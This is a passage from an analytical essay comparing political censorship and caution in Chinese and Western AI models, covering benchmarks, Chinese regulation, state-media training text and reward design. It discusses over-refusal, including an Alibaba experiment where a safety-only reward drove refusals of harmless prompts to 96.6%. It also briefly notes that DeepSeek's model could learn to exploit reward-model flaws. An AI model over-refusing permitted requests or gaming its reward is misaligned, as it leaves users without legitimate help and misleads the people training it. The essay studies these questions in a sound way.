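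The lean also typically fell when Chinese models ran inside a harness, a program that lets a model use tools and run commands as an agent. Ozerov used two harnesses for coding agents, Pi and DeepSeek's own, and in them models usually refused less and endorsed official positions less often. Requiring a yes-or-no answer also changed the results, sometimes substantially, and made models reason more often about which answer the tester expected. A score from an ordinary chat is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave when a company uses it for work.

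The most extreme effect of language comes from a French model. Mendès France (2026) collected 4,409 answers in French, English and Chinese in late October for *Europe, we have a problem*. When asked in Chinese about the internment camps in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, Mistral Medium denied that the camps existed in 69 of 70 answers. It never did so in its French and English answers, but there were only ten of these. American models denied that the camps existed in 2 of 138 answers. Mistral Large 4 refused Chinese-language requests for a tweet, a poster or a tribute marking the massacre of 4 June 1989, sometimes citing Chinese law.

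A Chinese model's answers can differ greatly between European languages, and Chinese is not always the language in which its answers differ most from the rest. Mendès France found that Qwen 3.5 gave the official line or refused in 77% of its answers in English but 44% in French.

### Benchmarks from interested companies

The German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark called "Training on the party line" on 28 September 2026. It consists of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China, including Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The scoring separates balanced answers from refusals, evasions and repetitions of the official position.

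Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of them. Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70% and Mistral Small to 92%. On general questions unrelated to China, the Chinese models were mostly balanced.

Aleph Alpha competes with the companies whose models it tested. It sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and businesses, and it makes Kolibri-1, the German model in Ozerov's comparison (Gerke, *Ein Sprachmodell für lange Texte*). It therefore has a motive to choose questions on which Chinese models do badly. But it published its method and sample answers, which others can check, and Ozerov's ranking shows a difference in the same direction.

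A similar caution applies to Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026), which announced a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B that Nous Research had retrained to reinforce Western values. To measure the change, Nous Research wrote 803 prompts in English and took two to four required facts for each from a published article. Grok 4.7 scored answers from 0 to 5 for stating those facts. The second measure was the share of answers that adopted the Chinese state's account as their own, and Grok had to quote the offending phrase in each.

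| Model | Country | Facts (0–5) | Answers adopting the state's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 3.65 | 0.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | United States | 3.22 | 0.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | China | 3.10 | 15% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | United States | 3.02 | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 2.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | China | 2.32 | 22% |

GLM 5.3 stated the facts better than Google's Gemma 4, but adopted the official account 30 times as often. A model can evidently report the facts and still endorse the state's conduct. A test of factual knowledge alone would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

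Interpretic AI, another company that modifies Qwen, got a far higher figure for the same model. According to anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the company put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese and had a language model judge the answers. The judge marked 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions (87%) as censored. Interpretic doesn't say which model it used as the judge or whether anyone checked the decisions by hand.

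The 22% and the 87% could both be right. Nous Research's prompts were in English and covered subjects such as education, the environment and data privacy. Pan and Xu's prompts were about people and events that the government has tried to erase, and Interpretic asked them in Chinese. "Censored" also covers more than answers that adopt the state's account. A figure for how many of Qwen's answers about China are propaganda means little without the questions, the language and the definition used.

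### Counting refusals and judging content

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether chatbots would correct false claims that favour Beijing. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time and ten Western ones 24%. They attribute the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots declining to answer. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, report that five Chinese chatbots failed 60% of the time in NewsGuard's audit a year earlier. The number of chatbots changed between the two audits, so the fall from 60% to 53% may not be an improvement.

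Lin and Blachez's explanation seems to contradict Ozerov's finding that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse. One possible reason is that NewsGuard audited chatbots, whose filters may have blocked questions that the models would have answered. Similarly, Pan and Xu collected their data through the programming interface, but in manual tests they also saw whole conversations and accounts censored. Another possible reason is the choice of questions, since a chatbot may decline to discuss a false claim about Taiwan's elections but answer a general question about Taiwan.

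Two studies with identical answers can rank models in opposite orders if they treat refusals differently. Suppose models A and B each receive 100 questions, and each answers 40 accurately and critically. Model A refuses its other 60, while model B answers its other 60 with the official line. The table shows how each method would score the two models.

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, as in Pan and Xu | 60% | 0% |
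| Failure to correct a false claim, as in Lin and Blachez | 60% | 60% |
| Adopting the state's account, as in Nous Research | 0% | 60% |
| Lean, as in Ozerov, with refusals as 0 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Lean, with refusals as +1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Lean, with refusals excluded | −1.0 | +0.2 |

Model A is more censored than model B by the first method and less censored by the third, and its lean ranges from −1.0 to +0.2 depending on the method. No single row is correct for every purpose. The failure rate is the relevant figure for a student who wants to know what happened in 1989, because a refusal tells them nothing. For someone who worries that users will absorb Beijing's views without noticing, model B is clearly worse.

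DeepSeek's recent models are the closest real cases to model A. The two-thirds refusal rate that Aleph Alpha found for V4 Pro would put it near the top of any ranking by refusals. In Nous Research's test, however, V4.1 Flash scored 16%, lower than Qwen's 22%. Refusals by V4.1 Flash could explain part of that difference, because a refusal contains no official claim for the judge to quote.

Refusals can also make a model seem more favourable to a country in one language than in another when it isn't. *Model Audit* describes a comparison in which a judge sees one model's answers to a question in Chinese and in English and picks the one more favourable to a given country. A refusal usually loses to a real answer. Suppose a model is equally favourable in both languages but refuses a fifth of the questions in English. The Chinese answer then wins that fifth and half of the rest, or 60% in total.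 *Model Audit* avoids this by dropping any question that the model refused in either language.

That correction affects American models too. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of these questions in one or both languages, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. Because the set includes questions about the leaders of several countries, this is further evidence that Chinese models are unusual in how they treat China, not in how often they refuse political questions in general.

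Comparing a model's answers in two languages can also miss a lean. A model that favours a country equally in every language will show almost no gap between languages, and *Cross-Model Audit* gives DeepSeek V4 Pro as an example. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model has no lean or that it has a strong and consistent one, and distinguishing the two requires a comparison with other models.

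### How the official position is put

Some answers give Beijing's position in the usual style of an AI assistant. When Pan and Xu asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that there was "no official information in China indicating that he is a democracy activist". It added that everyone should obey the law, then offered to try its best if the user gave more context. Apart from the content, the caution about sources and the closing offer could come from any chatbot. ChatGLM's refusals were also phrased as disclaimers, apologising that an AI assistant "can only provide objective information".

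Other answers drop the usual hedging and balance. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a study of three Chinese chatbots, found that DeepSeek refused most often but did so plainly, while Qwen and Ernie gave longer and sometimes misleading answers. Qwen, which says there is no single right answer about nursing homes, called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation" and "wholly divorced from the truth".

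A chatbot's behavior can also change abruptly when a question is sensitive. The media-research project Lingua Sinica found that GLM-4.7 gave detailed advice on preparing for a typhoon or visiting Shanghai after displaying six or seven steps of reasoning. On sensitive questions, it tended to stop reasoning as soon as it reached something like a mention of activists. When asked about Taiwan, it recited a fixed phrase from official statements, that the island is "an inseparable part of China's territory since ancient times".

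Both manners can appear in one reply. Jarvis AI describes an answer from Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States. It began with a fairly balanced account of American conditions and ended by defending China's management of the internet as a source of social stability. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) found that when asked about human rights or ethnic minorities in another country, some Chinese models often stopped discussing that country and recited China's official positions instead.

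These examples probably exaggerate how often the manner changes, because researchers looking for censorship quote the most striking replies. Pan and Xu found, more systematically, that the Chinese models' answers were shorter even when they didn't refuse. But those models' answers could be shorter on every subject, since Pan and Xu compared them with American models' answers and not with the same models' answers on other subjects. Nobody seems to have compared the number of hedges in a Chinese model's answers about Xinjiang with the number in its answers about, say, Northern Ireland or Kashmir. If the hedges disappeared only on Chinese subjects, the official position would look like an addition to the assistant's usual behaviour and not a product of the same training.

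## How Chinese political content enters a model

Beijing's positions can enter a Chinese lab's chatbot through its pretraining text, its post-training, or a filter around the finished product. The route matters when comparing countries because American labs train on some of the same text, so their models can pick up a lean from it too. Chinese law applies to all three routes.

### What the law requires

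The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. One article requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as obscenity, discrimination and false information. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it and then correct the model through further training, which changes the weights.

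*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national testing standard, sets numerical requirements for these duties. China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration issued the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it. Compliance is formally voluntary, but Bit Wise, writing about the 2024 draft in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, thought it might become binding in practice.

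The standard lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of socialist core values. A lab writes at least 2,000 test questions and asks its model a random selection of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The test applies to what the model itself writes, before any other processing, so a lab has to change what the weights produce and can't pass by putting a strict filter around a model that criticises the Party freely.

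The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer. The second list must include questions about China's system, image, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that refused everything about Chinese politics would fail. A model can pass by answering without harming the nation's image, and the simplest way to do that is to repeat the official position. This may partly explain why recent Chinese models refuse less and endorse the official position more. DeepSeek's many refusals don't contradict this explanation, because each lab writes its own lists.

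The standard also covers pretraining. A lab must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and must filter everything it keeps. The lab, or an agency it chooses, then checks at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% must be acceptable. It is hard to know how closely labs follow these rules. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies could use forbidden data and conceal it.

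### Registration and downloaded weights

A company must register a public chatbot before launching it in China. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reconstructs the procedure from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The company first files its algorithm, which is largely a formality. It then submits its blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for annotating training data, and gives the provincial internet regulator accounts for testing the model. If the answers don't satisfy the officials, the company fine-tunes the model and tries again. One lawyer said that it isn't really possible to fail, though a company can keep repeating this step for a long time. The interviews conflicted on some details, including who starts the process, and practice may have changed since.

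MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 registered services at the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 applications that call a registered model and had registered separately at the local level. The notice still cites the 2023 Measures as its legal basis. The changes of 2025 and 2026 supplemented the Measures through the testing standard and through the labelling and sector rules that China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes.

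These rules depend on where a service is offered, not on the developer's nationality. Apple has registered its Apple Intelligence service, and according to a November headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), the registration now extends to tablets and laptops. Pan and Xu overstate the requirement when they write that every Chinese model needs government approval before release. The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface, but they exempt development work that never reaches the public there and contain no rule on publishing weights.

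A hospital in Lyon that runs Qwen on its own computers is therefore not covered by the law. The law may still affect the model it uses, because Alibaba has a reason to train Qwen to pass Chinese tests, and the results of that training stay in the weights. The Measures don't prevent a lab from making a separate version for export, but the lab would then have to train and maintain two models.

### State media in the training text

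Content from Chinese state media also enters models that no Chinese regulator has tested. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used six linked studies to trace how this happens.

Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn largely from Common Crawl, for long sequences of words shared with two collections of Chinese news. One collection held 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and the other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for teaching Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching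 documents came from a known government or news site, so a lab that excluded those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

Outsiders cannot search the training data of GPT or Claude in this way, so Waight and colleagues gave five of these models the first ten words of phrases typical of state media and asked for the next ten. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as high a share as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. This suggests that the text was very probably in their training data.

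In the next study, researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They started with Llama 2, an American model trained on little Chinese text, and further trained each of several copies on one kind of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is a democracy.

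Scripted news therefore has a greater effect than Chinese text in general. But ordinary web pages also made the model more favourable, so state scripts may not explain all of the slant. The model in the experiment was also small and had seen little Chinese before being trained on a high concentration of it, and nobody outside the labs knows how closely this resembles commercial training.

### American models asked in Chinese

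If models learn about Chinese politics partly from Chinese text, American models should also be more favourable to Beijing when the question is in Chinese. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers so that both in each pair were in the same language, and asked nine research assistants which was more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, so GPT-3.5 wasn't simply more positive in Chinese.

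With a language model as the judge, the figures were 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o, and 69% for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus. The larger model in each pair had the higher figure, so greater ability did not remove the effect. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Party gave similar results.

These percentages measure how consistent the difference is, not how large. If every Chinese answer were slightly warmer than the English one, and the judge noticed every time, the figure would be 100%. A model would score only 75% if it praised the Party lavishly in three-quarters of its Chinese answers and criticised it more harshly than in English in the rest.

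The last study tested whether the pattern holds outside China. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language, so their own media probably supply much of the text in that language. The less free a country's press was, the more models tended to favour its government in that language compared with English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. But neither Chinese regulation nor the politics of the models' American developers can explain it.

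Ozerov suggests a rival explanation that may account for part of the effect: a model uses the language of the prompt to guess where the user is and what answer is wanted there. Both explanations can contribute, since a model could learn which answers people in a country expect only from its training text.

Lim and Röttger's figures can be used to roughly separate the effect of language from that of the developer, because American models show the language effect too. On Chinese issues, switching from English to Chinese raised the balance of favourable over unfavourable texts by an average of 26 points for their two American models and about 42 for their two Chinese ones. If language alone affects every model equally, 26 of the 42 points are unrelated to the developer's country. The other 16 could come from post-training or from a larger share of Chinese text in pretraining. On this crude estimate,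 based on only two models from each country, language alone accounts for more than half of the change in the Chinese models.

### The case for deliberate intervention

Pan and Xu argue that companies limit their models on purpose to comply with the government, and that training text can't explain the whole difference in refusals between Chinese and American models. Chinese text should affect a model most when the question is in Chinese. If the text were the only cause, a Chinese model should behave much more like an American one in English. Refusals fell in English, but by much less than the gap between the two countries' models.

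Two problems weaken the comparison. It rests on three Chinese models, because Ernie Bot took no English questions. Chinese text can also influence a model's English answers, as the extra training in Waight and colleagues' experiment did with Llama 2. A lab that used a great deal of censored Chinese text could therefore get a model that gave politically slanted answers in both languages without anyone intending it.

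Models are also unlikely to learn refusals from pretraining text in any language, whereas favourable descriptions of the Party are common in Chinese text. This largely reconciles the two studies. Pan and Xu counted refusals and found that the developer's country mattered more than the language, while Waight and colleagues compared the content of answers and found a strong effect of language in models from American companies.

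Pan and Xu quote better evidence of intervention from the regulator's report on an enforcement campaign that ran from April to July 2025. According to the report, BaiChuan gave up questionable data sources and strengthened its filtering, and other companies blocked politically sensitive content more accurately. Part of this intervention concerned the choice of training data, which can itself be a way to censor a model, so "intervention" and "data" are not wholly separate causes.

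ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models from before the Measures took effect, refused far less often than the other three, which is a further hint that regulation led to refusals. But it is a single model, and it came from a university, which may have been less cautious than a company. Pan and Xu state that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. They also used the companies' programming interfaces, so some of the refusals may have come from filters rather than the models.

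### The same topics, different answers

Testing downloaded weights rules out a separate filter as the cause of a model's answers. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested nine small open-weight models, eight from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and OpenBMB in China and one from Microsoft. He first tested whether the models detect sensitive topics by training a simple classifier on a model's internal numbers for prompts about five topics, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and then testing it on a sixth. In the eight models with published results, the classifier correctly distinguished sensitive prompts from matched harmless ones 94% to 100% of the time, and it scored 99% on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

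These figures are somewhat inflated, because Frank used only 48 prompts, with just two for some topics, and chose the layer (one of a model's successive processing steps) that gave the best result. Phi-4-mini and Zhipu's GLM-4 scored 83% and 79% in a band of middle layers fixed in advance, still well above the roughly 50% he got after shuffling the labels. American and Chinese models evidently both distinguish these topics from others, so recognition can't explain why their answers differ.

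The answers differed a great deal. Two people classified Chinese-language replies from four of the models, and the table gives the share of each model's replies in each category. A reply could fall into more than one.

| Model | Country | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | China | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
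| GLM-4-9B | China | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | United States | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Each model gave 32 replies, but half of them came from a control condition that didn't change the models' behaviour, so each model faced only 16 different questions. Still, the difference between Qwen and GLM-4 is far too large to be due to chance. The most accurate of the four models is Chinese, so whatever produced Qwen's replies doesn't affect every model made in China.

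Lack of knowledge isn't the explanation either, at least for Zhipu's GLM-Z1. It answered all 32 of Frank's English questions with accurate detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused 3 of the 16 Chinese ones. To answer in English, it must have learned the facts in pretraining, and later training probably taught it when to withhold them. Frank reaches the same conclusion about the models in general.

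He also ran a wider screen of 46 models, 38 of which returned usable data. Each received 32 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects and 32 parallel ones about Western events, such as the shootings at Kent State University in place of Tiananmen. Four models, three of them Chinese and the other Amazon's Nova, were much more restrictive on the Chinese subjects. Another 29 showed little or no difference, including Moonshot's Kimi K2. Kimi K2 had shown a gap of 88 points in a trial with only eight prompts, but the gap fell to 9 points with 32. Frank's other behavioural results rest on only 16 Chinese questions, so they are also suspect unless the differences are very large.

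His claim about the tone of questions is plausible, but one Microsoft model and a handful of refusals aren't enough to establish it. He reports that Chinese models refused even a neutral question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused only heated ones. If that held generally, it would help distinguish a ban on a subject from ordinary caution, which should increase as a request becomes more inflammatory. But Phi-4-mini refused none of the English prompts, which ranged from neutral to provocative. Its few refusals were all in Chinese, and all 16 Chinese prompts were accusatory or provocative, so it had no neutral Chinese question to refuse. Of the seven Chinese models with published English figures, only two, both versions of Qwen, refused anything in English.

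### Whether the political layer is separable

In the argument from shared manner, Beijing's positions are an addition to an otherwise ordinary assistant. The argument holds only if adding them doesn't change the assistant's hedges, disclaimers and other habits.

The political content stays largely within the models' answers on Chinese subjects. Another language model scored the nine models' answers from 1 for neutral to 5 for pure propaganda. The two Qwen3.5 models averaged 5 on Chinese subjects when asked in Chinese, and about 1 on the parallel Western ones. The scoring model was harsher than a human rater, who agreed with only 14 of the 43 answers it marked as evasive in a related task. But that can hardly account for a four-point difference on a five-point scale. Chinese models' answers on abortion and divorce also resemble American models' answers, which suggests that the political training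 has little effect on other subjects.

Evidence from models' internal representations is mixed. Frank compared how five models represent politically sensitive prompts with how they represent harmful requests, such as help with fraud. In four models, the two kinds of representation were almost unrelated. In GLM-4, the representation of harmful requests overlapped heavily with that of one set of political prompts (a cosine of 0.93 at an early layer) and only slightly with that of another (0.16). Even unrelated representations may lead to the same behaviour. When Frank suppressed Qwen3-8B's general tendency to refuse harmful requests, its political refusals also disappeared.

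Frank also suppressed the models' response to political sensitivity. Qwen3-8B then confused historical events, sometimes substituting Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. Frank writes that accurate answers emerged in the other three models without the censorship, but his counts show a smaller change than that suggests, from 15 accurate answers out of 32 to 17. This evidence is not yet enough to say that removing the political layer would leave an ordinary assistant.

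The Chinese compliance process tests for political content alongside other kinds of harm. Under the testing standard, the questions a model must refuse cover 17 risks, from subversion and separatism to pornography and discrimination by sex or age. Labs may well train for these risks together too. A Chinese assistant that refuses to write something obscene or hateful may therefore be following Chinese law, so its refusal is poor evidence that commercial pressure makes companies everywhere cautious.

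The standard doesn't require hedges or disclaimers in a model's answers. It tells companies to disclose a service's limitations in places such as the home page and the user agreement, which doesn't explain why a model would say "it depends" about nursing homes. Chinese political rules can explain Chinese assistants' answers about Taiwan and some of their refusals, but not why they hedge and disclaim much as American assistants do. The political content can therefore be separated well enough to use these assistants as evidence about hedges and disclaimers, but not about refusals.

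## Shared training methods and commercial reasons for caution

If Chinese rules don't account for Chinese assistants' hedges and disclaimers, two likely sources are the training methods that labs in different countries share and the commercial interests of companies that sell assistants. The two are hard to tell apart, because a company pursues its interests partly through training. The labs' technical reports explain in some detail how training makes a model cautious, but contain much less about why a company wants a cautious model.

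### How a reward produces caution

Labs usually begin with written guidelines. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used them for GPT-5. OpenAI had a separate policy for each category of risky request, such as privacy or illicit activity. It showed a model each request with the relevant policy, recorded the model's reasoning and answer, and used a second model to filter out unsafe answers. It then removed the policy text from the remaining examples and trained on them, so that the finished model would follow the policy without seeing it.

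Next, the lab fits a scoring system, called a reward model, to comparisons between answers. A common type, which *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) applies to Meta's Llama 3, gives each answer a score r such that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters prefer a cautious answer to a direct one three times out of four, a reward model that matches their preferences will score the cautious answer ln 3, or about 1.1 points, higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant's weights to favour the higher-scoring answer, so the assistant can end up giving the cautious answer nearly every time, even though raters preferred the direct one a quarter of the time.

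Many labs add a penalty for harmful answers. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives an exact formula from an experiment by Alibaba. An answer normally receives its helpfulness score, but an unsafe answer receives at most −10 and a refusal at most −5. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to drink wine while taking a common painkiller. A direct "yes, a glass is fine" has a helpfulness of 3, and a longer answer that lists exceptions and suggests asking a pharmacist has 2. (These two scores are invented.) If the safety classifier flags the direct answer one time in ten and never flags the cautious one, the average rewards are:

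- direct answer: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−10) = 1.7
- cautious answer: 2
- refusal: −5

The cautious answer wins even though it is less helpful. The direct answer would win only if the classifier flagged it less than one time in 13.

Alibaba also tried a simpler reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for any other. Under this reward, the direct answer in the example would average 0.9, while the cautious answer and the refusal would each get 1. Alibaba trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each reward. When the models answered test prompts without a separate reasoning step, the refusal rate was 12.9% for the original, 96.6% for the copy trained only for safety, and 5.3% for the copy that also lost points for refusing.

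The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the safety-only copy must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts. The other copy was also much safer than the original. WildGuard, an American safety classifier, judged 98.1% of its answers safe, compared with 64.7% of the original's. That copy had evidently learned to answer harmful prompts safely without refusing them.

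In Alibaba's experiment, the two copies started from the same weights, but the reward caused their refusal rates to end up 91 points apart. A shared training method therefore doesn't determine how often an assistant refuses. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* similarly concludes that companies' design choices decide how models answer contested questions, but its argument, unlike Alibaba's experiment, assumes that training data varies little between companies. Outsiders can't check this assumption because, as the paper also reports, no company discloses its data.

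OpenAI's reward instead multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, and a refusal can count as helpful if it offers useful alternatives. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request for technical details on igniting a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's older o3 model gave full details, but flatly refused when the same request sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 declined to give the details, recommended working under a licensed pyrotechnician, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. Rewarding such redirection may help explain why OpenAI's models still advise nearly every patient to see a professional, though they rarely add that they aren't doctors.

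### From a research formula to common practice

The idea that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless" comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by researchers at Anthropic. They chose the three words because the words were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what the researchers wanted from an AI. They also called the criteria ambiguous and expected helping the user to conflict with avoiding harm to others.

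In 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* turned the formula into a training procedure. Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two replies at each step. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply, while others tried to provoke the model into doing harm. Their choices were used to train the models that supplied the rewards. Assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into doing harm than those trained on both kinds of data. Anthropic didn't release Claude to the public until 2023, so the formula wasn't yet protecting a product, though the company may have expected to sell one.

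DeepSeek later made a similar division between helpfulness and safety. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve "helpfulness and harmlessness". To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had its own V3 model compare pairs of answers, four times per pair, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines.

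DeepSeek scored each general request with only one of these reward models, so a direct answer to a safety request earned no reward for being useful, much as with Alibaba's safety-only reward. Yet R1 refused only 5.6% of the questions in DeepSeek's safety test. One likely reason is that DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 training steps. It found that with longer training the model could learn to exploit flaws in the reward model.

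More recent papers describe training methods that rely less on human raters, and they contain little about safety. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced its earlier reward models with written rubrics, and the model judges its own answers with the help of a small number of human annotations. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward system that covers more than 20 kinds of task and includes a reward model trained on human preferences to improve "engagement and helpfulness".

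Mistral trained the models in *Ministral 3* (2026) to imitate its larger Medium 3, then had a reward model rank pairs of their answers. For the reasoning versions, another model also checked answers against rubrics covering qualities such as faithfulness to the prompt. Neither Mistral's recipe nor DeepSeek's description of V4's post-training includes a safety stage. That omission would fit Mistral's reputation for permissive models, but a lab can train for safety without publishing how. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues note that companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, and that disclosing how a model learned to block harmful content could help people bypass its safeguards.

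These changes also affect the American-opinion explanation. If a model does most of the rating, the ratings depend less on the nationality of human raters and more on the model's leanings. A lab in Hangzhou that uses its previous model as a judge could give its new model opinions that nobody at the lab holds.

### Shared data and different definitions of harm

Labs share data as well as methods. Alibaba took the prompts for its safety experiment from WildJailbreak, a public collection from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Alibaba scored helpfulness with a model built on HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings published by the American chipmaker Nvidia. DeepSeek took some prompts for its helpfulness comparisons from public datasets. Western labs also use Chinese methods. Mistral trains its reasoning models with GRPO, a DeepSeek algorithm that reinforces answers that score above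 the average of several attempts at the same question.

American preference data influenced at least one Chinese model, but Alibaba's experiment doesn't show that the company trained its main assistants on the same data. If Alibaba did, Qwen could have picked up American raters' preferences without copying any American model's answers.

Labs can use the same method while disagreeing about what is harmful. The *Qwen3Guard* report compares Alibaba's safety classifier with American ones on Chinese-language prompts. The scores combine how many harmful prompts a classifier catches with how few false alarms it raises, and 100 is perfect. On translated prompts from an American test of general harms, Alibaba's largest classifier scored 88.0, Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 70.3 and Nvidia's NemoGuard scored 60.7. On Alibaba's own set of politically sensitive prompts, the same classifiers scored 88.6,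 19.8 and 5.7. Alibaba wrote that test, which favours its own classifier. But both sets of prompts were in Chinese, so the American classifiers' scores fell mainly because they don't classify most of the political material as harmful. Using Alibaba's classifier as a reward would therefore teach a model to avoid subjects that it wouldn't learn to avoid with Meta's.

### What companies write about their reasons

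A company that sells an assistant has reasons besides its reputation to want caution. One is liability. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Another is that business customers put the model in front of the public under their own names. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers by September 2025. App stores also set rules. Apple tells developers that medical apps should remind users to check with a doctor before making medical decisions. Advertisers, too, generally don't want their products next to offensive text.

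These reasons are plausible, but the claim that they shape models rests mostly on inference. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues list regulation, reputation and real concern about misuse among the pressures on AI companies, but this is a think tank's judgment, not a company's admission. Yuan and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, give safety and usefulness as the reasons for moving away from flat refusals.

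DeepSeek's rules for its official service are the most direct evidence. When a conversation contains a word from a list of sensitive terms, the service sends it to DeepSeek-V3 with eleven rules and uses V3's assessment to decide whether to withdraw the answer. Several rules seem intended to protect a company. The assistant mustn't promise service upgrades or sign contracts on a company's behalf, give unverified high-risk investment advice, or offer baseless legal advice that could lead users into bad decisions, "thereby triggering legal risks". It's unclear from the wording whether the risks are the user's or DeepSeek's. Other rules concern discrimination, violence and compliance with local law, so the list mixes commercial, moral and legal reasons. An answer that breaks one of the content rules is still a violation if it includes a disclaimer.

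A company's published principles are a poor guide to how its model behaves. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave Anthropic four points out of six for its stated commitment to free expression and Mistral none, but Mistral's model accepted far more of the researchers' contentious prompts than Anthropic's did.

### Tests that could separate motive from method

If commercial motives are necessary for caution, organisations with nothing to sell should build much less cautious models. The Allen Institute, a non-profit, is a partial test. In SpeechMap's ranking of labs by willingness to write contentious speeches, it was in the middle of the commercial companies, next to Moonshot. But the institute also has a reputation to protect, and it produces safety data such as WildJailbreak, so its models' refusals may reflect its own research interests. Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, is another possible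 test.

A company can also offer the same weights with and without a filter, and DeepSeek has published a comparison of the two. It wrote 560 risky questions in Chinese and translated them into English, for 1,120 in all. The questions covered discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, with no separate category for Chinese politics. DeepSeek used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

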